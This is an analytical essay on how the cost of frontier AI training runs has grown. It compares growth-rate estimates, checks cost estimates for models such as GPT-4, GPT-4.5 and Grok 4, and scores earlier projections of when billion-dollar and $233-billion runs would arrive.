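The new rate of 0.38 OOMs per year lies between the two rates from 2023, 0.49 for all systems and 0.2 for large-scale ones. It is almost twice the large-scale rate, although both describe the top of the field. Part of the difference comes from how Cottier chose the models.

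Cottier and colleagues compared four ways of selecting frontier models. Most gave similar growth rates, as did taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. The exception was selecting models by how far they stood above the compute trend. This method sets what the study calls an "artificially flat floor", which excludes many earlier models. The early models it keeps are unusually expensive, which flattens the fitted line.

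The 2023 large-scale sample came from a rule of this kind, with a few models added by eye. Ranking avoids the problem because the sample always includes the ten largest models at the time, however small they are. Epoch AI's list has AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in 2017, but it also includes an image classifier at $600 in 2016 and GPT-2 at $4,000 in 2019. It is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.2 and 0.38 comes from selection, since the new study also changed the prices and added 18 months of data.

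Cheap early models make the line steeper, so 2.4x per year might describe the top ten as a group better than it describes the most expensive run. But the cost of the most expensive run also grew 2.4x per year over a longer period, from AlphaGo Zero to xAI's Grok 4, listed at $500M in July 2025.

### Checks against reported costs

Very few developers publish both the chip-hours and the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues found two runs they could use, for OPT-175B and BLOOM, both large language models from 2022.

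| Model | Reported cost | Cloud-price estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2M | $2.0M | $0.8M to $0.9M |
| OPT-175B | $1.98M | $1.5M | $0.7M |

The BLOOM figure is partly an inference. The whole project had a €3M grant, and the final run of the largest model used 37% of the project's energy, so the authors assigned that run 37% of the grant. The OPT-175B figure comes from Meta's training log.

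In both cases the amortized estimate is too low, by about 30% for BLOOM and 65% for OPT-175B. The OPT-175B gap may be overstated, because if Meta's $2,500 an hour was a rental price, it should be compared with the cloud-price estimate, which was off by 25%. Two models are too few to measure a bias, but they suggest that the amortized estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Experiments and staff

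The 2023 report had left out experiments and salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development project for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

They assumed that a project's total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Meta's developers had estimated the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its main run, and smaller versions of BLOOM had used about 63% of that project's compute. To estimate staff costs, the authors counted the contributors named in each paper. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project, and they put median pay at $330,000 a year.

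On these assumptions, researchers, engineers and managers account for 29% to 49% of the development cost if company shares count as pay, and 19% to 33% if they don't. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors and whose TPUs were cheap for Google. Hardware accounts for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. With the median multiplier of 2.2, the final training run accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the development cost.

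The staff share of development costs hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284. If this is also true of other models, total development costs have grown about as fast as the cost of the final training run, but the evidence is limited.

### A billion-dollar run by 2027

Cottier and colleagues then projected the trend forward from GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data:

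1. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and cost an estimated $40M to train.
2. To reach $1B, the cost has to grow 25-fold, or by 1.40 OOMs.
3. At 0.38 OOMs per year, this takes 3.7 years and ends in November 2026.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" (2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Across the 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, that date ranges from March 2026 with the fastest growth to late 2027 with the slowest. If GPT-4 cost twice as much as estimated, as cloud prices would imply, the date would be about nine months earlier.

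The 2023 trends put a $1B training run in mid-2027 at the all-systems rate and in late 2034 at the large-scale rate. The new projection is close to the all-systems date. At 2.4x per year from GPT-4, a run would cost $233B in early 2033, which is also within a year of when the all-systems trend reaches that cost.

### Has growth sped up to 3.5x?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a higher rate of 3.5x per year for training costs, but states no period, sample or method for this figure. Epoch AI's other publications give lower rates. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, reports 2.5x and projects that growth of 2x to 3x per year will continue until 2030. Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024), the page with the list of costs, still gives 2.4x in its text, although the doubling time in its title implies 2.8x.

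The subtraction from the 2023 report can serve as a rough check. On the dashboard, the compute of frontier language models grows 5x per year (0.70 OOMs) and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49x (0.17 OOMs). The difference is 0.53 OOMs, or 3.4x per year, which is very close to 3.5x. But the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend only in 2023. With Epoch AI's longer-run rate of 1.35x for hardware performance per dollar, the result is 3.7x.

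This shows that 3.5x is consistent with Epoch AI's other trends, but it is not independent evidence, since Epoch AI may have derived the figure this way. The method also seems to overestimate cost growth. For the period of the 2024 study, Epoch AI put compute growth at 4x to 5x per year. Subtracting 0.14 OOMs for better chips gives cost growth of 2.9x to 3.6x, well above the 2.4x the study measured. One likely reason is that the 0.14 covers only 32-bit arithmetic. Developers were moving to 16-bit arithmetic, which chips do much faster, so each dollar bought more training than the 0.14 implies.

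The estimates for individual models suggest a rate in between. Costs grew 2.9x per year from GPT-3, at $2M in 2020, to Grok 4. Costs have therefore probably risen faster since 2020 than the 2.4x per year measured from 2016, but the evidence supports about 3x better than 3.5x. Company spending is consistent with either rate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total compute spending is growing by 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, though this includes experiments and the cost of serving users.

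### Why the machines grew more slowly than the runs

The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the cost of training runs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9x per year between 2019 and 2025 (90% CI 1.8x to 2.1x).

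The difference is mainly because training runs have become longer. Using the same machine for twice as long uses up about twice as much of its value, so the amortized cost doubles even though the purchase price is the same. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by 1.4x per year since 2020. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7x per year, more than enough to account for the 2.4x.

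Pilz and colleagues also point to rising staff costs, but these can't explain the gap, because the 2.4x covers only hardware and energy. The inclusion of government and university systems in their sample may matter more. The performance of those systems grew by 1.9x per year, compared with 2.7x for systems owned by companies, which carry out nearly all the largest training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Frontier runs have been getting longer and would reach that limit around 2027 (90% CI 2025 to 2029). After that, the cost of a run could grow only as fast as the cost of its hardware, so developers would have to increase their spending on chips by more than 1.9x per year for the cost of runs to keep growing at the earlier pace.

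## How the projections compare with actual frontier training costs

Some of the dates in these projections have passed, so the projections can be checked against later training runs. Developers rarely publish what a frontier run cost, so most of the "actual" costs below are also estimates, which outsiders made from chip counts, training times and prices. Many come from Epoch AI, which also published the projections.

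The projections are comparable only with costs of the same kind. Cottier projected amortized costs, and estimates based on cloud prices have usually been about twice as high. His projections are also in 2020 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 18% from 2020 to 2023 and 21% from 2020 to 2024. His figures of $350M and $80M for 2030 are averages across many systems, so a single record-setting run can't confirm or refute them. The projections scored below are all for the most expensive run.

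### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI lists the amortized cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as $40M. Stanford's 2024 AI Index estimated $78M using cloud prices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that training it cost more than $100M. All three figures could be right. If the final run is a quarter to a third of the development cost, as the 2024 study suggests, a $40M run implies a project cost of $120M to $160M, which is consistent with Altman's figure.

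For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP. It estimated each input as a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU of the time), based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona
- 90 to 165 days of training, probably from May to September 2024
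- $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour

The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 H100 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. Multiplying the chips by the hours gives 185 million H100-hours, which cost about $390M. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the 80% range for the total cost is roughly $200M to $750M. Cloud prices suit this estimate because OpenAI rented nearly all its computing in 2024.

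Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, having trained it on chips it owned. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, a third more than the midpoint for GPT-4.5, and priced them in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490M. Adding up depreciation and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490M, of which electricity is about $40M. Both figures depend on the chip-hour estimate, which is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how far it scaled up from Grok 3.

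The two methods give similar estimates because renting H100s cost little more than owning them. GPT-4.5's cloud-price cost is therefore probably closer to its amortized cost than GPT-4's was to its own.

| Run | Released | Estimated cost | Kind of cost | In 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40M | Amortized | $34M |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390M | Cloud price | $320M |
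| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490M | Both | $420M |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost rose twelvefold in 2.3 years, or by 0.47 orders of magnitude per year. Using GPT-4's cloud-price cost instead of its amortized cost lowers the rate to 0.34. Keeping the amortized cost but counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, lowers it to just under 0.4.

### The rest of the research budget

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5B on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and another $1.8B on running its models for users. These figures come from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, and the documents included projections for the last quarter. The reports listed $3B for training and a $1B charge for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI reached $5B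 by assuming this meant two years, which puts the full cost of the research compute at $2B.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared R&D compute budgets with the cost of the final training runs behind released models. They added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

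| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5B | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141M | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216M | 12.3% |

The two Chinese budgets are reported figures, but the costs of the final runs are again estimates. The share of MiniMax's budget spent on final runs depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5M to $51M. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the budget still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

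The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Total R&D compute cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The 2024 study had assumed a ratio of 1.2 to 4, but that covered only the compute used to develop a single model. A company's budget also pays for research towards later models.

This matters for one of Cottier's original questions, who could afford to build such systems. If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor that can learn this from the leader could reproduce the result for much less. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

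The difference in cost between a training run and a whole project may also explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1B. GPT-4.5's training run, probably the most expensive of that year for which there is a detailed estimate, cost well under half of that. But if compute for the whole project cost 2.2 times as much as the run, the median ratio in the 2024 study, it would have cost about $860M.

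### Signs of billion-dollar runs in 2026

Costs for individual runs in 2026 are much harder to establish. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* that Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3B to $5B. The article gives no method for the estimate, and it is unclear whether Patel meant the final run or the whole project.

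Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a rough check. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945B in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10B in the third quarter alone, compared with $433M in all of 2023.

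These totals include the cost of serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1B on R&D compute and $2.7B on serving its models, a 60% share for R&D. The calculation for the first nine months of 2026 is then:

1. Total compute spending was about $19B.
2. If R&D still took 60%, it came to about $11B.
3. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of that, they cost $1.1B to $2.6B in total.

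The true figure may be lower. Anthropic's revenue reached $17B in the third quarter, up from $4.5B in all of 2025, so customers probably use a larger share of its chips than before. The total also covers several models.

OpenAI had committed to spending about $50B on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. At the same percentages, its final training runs would cost $3B to $7B for the year. A single run of more than $1B in 2026 is therefore likely at OpenAI and plausible at Anthropic. Patel's range looks high for one final run, but not for a whole project.

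These runs may also have become harder to price. Anthropic says short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it spent $5.0B on short-term compute in the third quarter (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The two ways of pricing Grok 4 agreed in 2025, but they could give quite different estimates for a run in 2026.

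### Scoring the projections

GPT-4.5 is the best available benchmark for the start of 2025. OpenAI did not release it until late February, but it had probably finished training in September 2024. Cottier compared his $60M extrapolation with Cotra's forecast, which he took to include runs that developers had not yet announced. If only models published by the start of 2025 counted, the most expensive on Epoch AI's list would be Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50M, and Cottier's extrapolation would look almost exactly right.

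| Projection | Projected cost | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva at 0.49 OOMs per year | $60M at the start of 2025 | $320M | 5 times too low |
| Minerva at 0.24 OOMs per year | $13M at the start of 2025 (rounded to $10M in the 2023 report) | $320M | 25 times too low |
| Cottier's independent impression | $200M at the start of 2025 | $320M | 1.6 times too low |
| Cottier's all-things-considered view | $380M at the start of 2025 | $320M | 1.2 times too high |
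| Cotra, 2020 | $1B in 2025 | $320M | 3 times too high |
| Lohn and Musser's trend line | $450M at the end of 2021 | Under $10M | Over 45 times too high |
| The 2024 study's trend line | $300M in July 2025 | $490M | 1.6 times too low |

The last row is in 2023 dollars, and the others, except Lohn and Musser's, are in 2020 dollars. Lohn and Musser did not expect the trend line checked in their row to last. The most expensive 2021 model on Epoch AI's list is Megatron-Turing NLG, at $4M, which supports Cottier's 70% confidence that no run that year cost more than $45M.

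Both of Cottier's judgement-based starting costs did much better than his extrapolations. The estimate for GPT-4.5 isn't precise enough to show which of the two was better, since its 80% range is about $170M to $620M in 2020 dollars.

Cottier's growth rate of 0.2 OOMs per year looks too low, but it was meant to apply from 2025 onwards, and most of the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 came before that. At 0.2, the most expensive training run would cost about $1.2B in current dollars by the end of 2026, compared with about $2.4B if growth continued from Grok 4 at 0.47. The rough figures for OpenAI fit the faster rate better. Cottier also expected growth to exceed 0.3 OOMs per year for at least a few years before transformative AI, and from GPT-4 to Grok 4 it did by every measure above.

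Cotra's $1B was too high, but it was proportionally closer than the $60M extrapolation, even though she made her forecast more than two years earlier. The slow growth she predicted after 2025 also offsets some of the error. Doubling every two years takes $1B to $2B by the end of 2026, or about $2.5B in current dollars. Extending the growth between GPT-4 and Grok 4 gives a similar figure, $2.4B, so her forecast could turn out to be more accurate for 2026 than for 2025.

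The 2024 study projected that a training run would cost $1B by the start of 2027. Grok 4's cost was already well above the study's trend line, and if costs grew 2.4x per year from there, they would reach $1B in April 2026. The projection was therefore probably right, and if anything slightly late.

### Why the starting point was too low

The extrapolations failed mainly because they started from Minerva, which was not the most expensive training run of 2022. GPT-4, which cost more, finished training that August, less than two months after Google published Minerva. OpenAI revealed the date in March 2023, six weeks after Cottier's report came out. In the report, Cottier had put the chance that Minerva was the year's most expensive run, including any that developers had not announced, at more than 70%.

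GPT-4 cost about ten times as much as Minerva. Growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude per year from GPT-4's cost gives $260M for the start of 2025 if counted from the model's release, or $500M if counted from the end of its training. GPT-4.5's cost of $320M is between the two. The fast growth rate was therefore about right for this period, even though Cottier had measured it on average systems rather than the most expensive ones.

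The slower growth rate would have given too low a projection even from a higher starting cost. Cottier considered that his starting cost of $3.2M might be ten times too low. The higher figure, $32M, is almost exactly what GPT-4 turned out to cost, but growth of 0.24 orders of magnitude per year from there gave only $130M for 2025.

The 2023 estimate of Minerva's cost seems to have been sound. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further, with about 8% more compute, and Epoch AI's newer method puts PaLM's cost at $3M. The estimate's weakness was that it relied on published systems. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, and GPT-4.5 about five months after. When costs grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, a six-month delay alone makes frontier costs based on published systems too low by a factor of about 1.8.

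### New dates for a $233 billion run

Starting the projection from Grok 4 instead of Minerva changes when a training run would cost $233B, Cottier's threshold of 1% of US GDP in 2021.

| Growth (OOMs per year) | Earlier projection | Starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2032, from Minerva | Early 2031 |
| 0.38 | Early 2033, from GPT-4 | Late 2032 |
| 0.2 | 2047, from Minerva | 2039 |

The higher starting cost brings the slow projection forward by eight years but the fast one by only about one. The fast projection already included a steep rise in costs between 2022 and 2025, which did happen.

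For comparison, Anthropic was spending on all its computing at a rate of close to $40B a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Compute was more than half of the $17.5B in operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports for the quarter in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company has also signed commitments of about $895B, mostly for computing and infrastructure, but Rijo notes that these stretch over the next two decades.

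If final runs still took about 10% of R&D compute spending, a developer spending $233B on a final run, or 1% of US GDP in 2021, would be spending $2.3 trillion a year on R&D compute, or 10% of that GDP. Total R&D compute spending would pass $233B much sooner, when a year's final runs cost about $23B. If one run accounts for most of that $23B, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, spending would reach that point in early 2029 if costs grow from Grok 4's by 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, and in early 2030 if they grow by 0.38.
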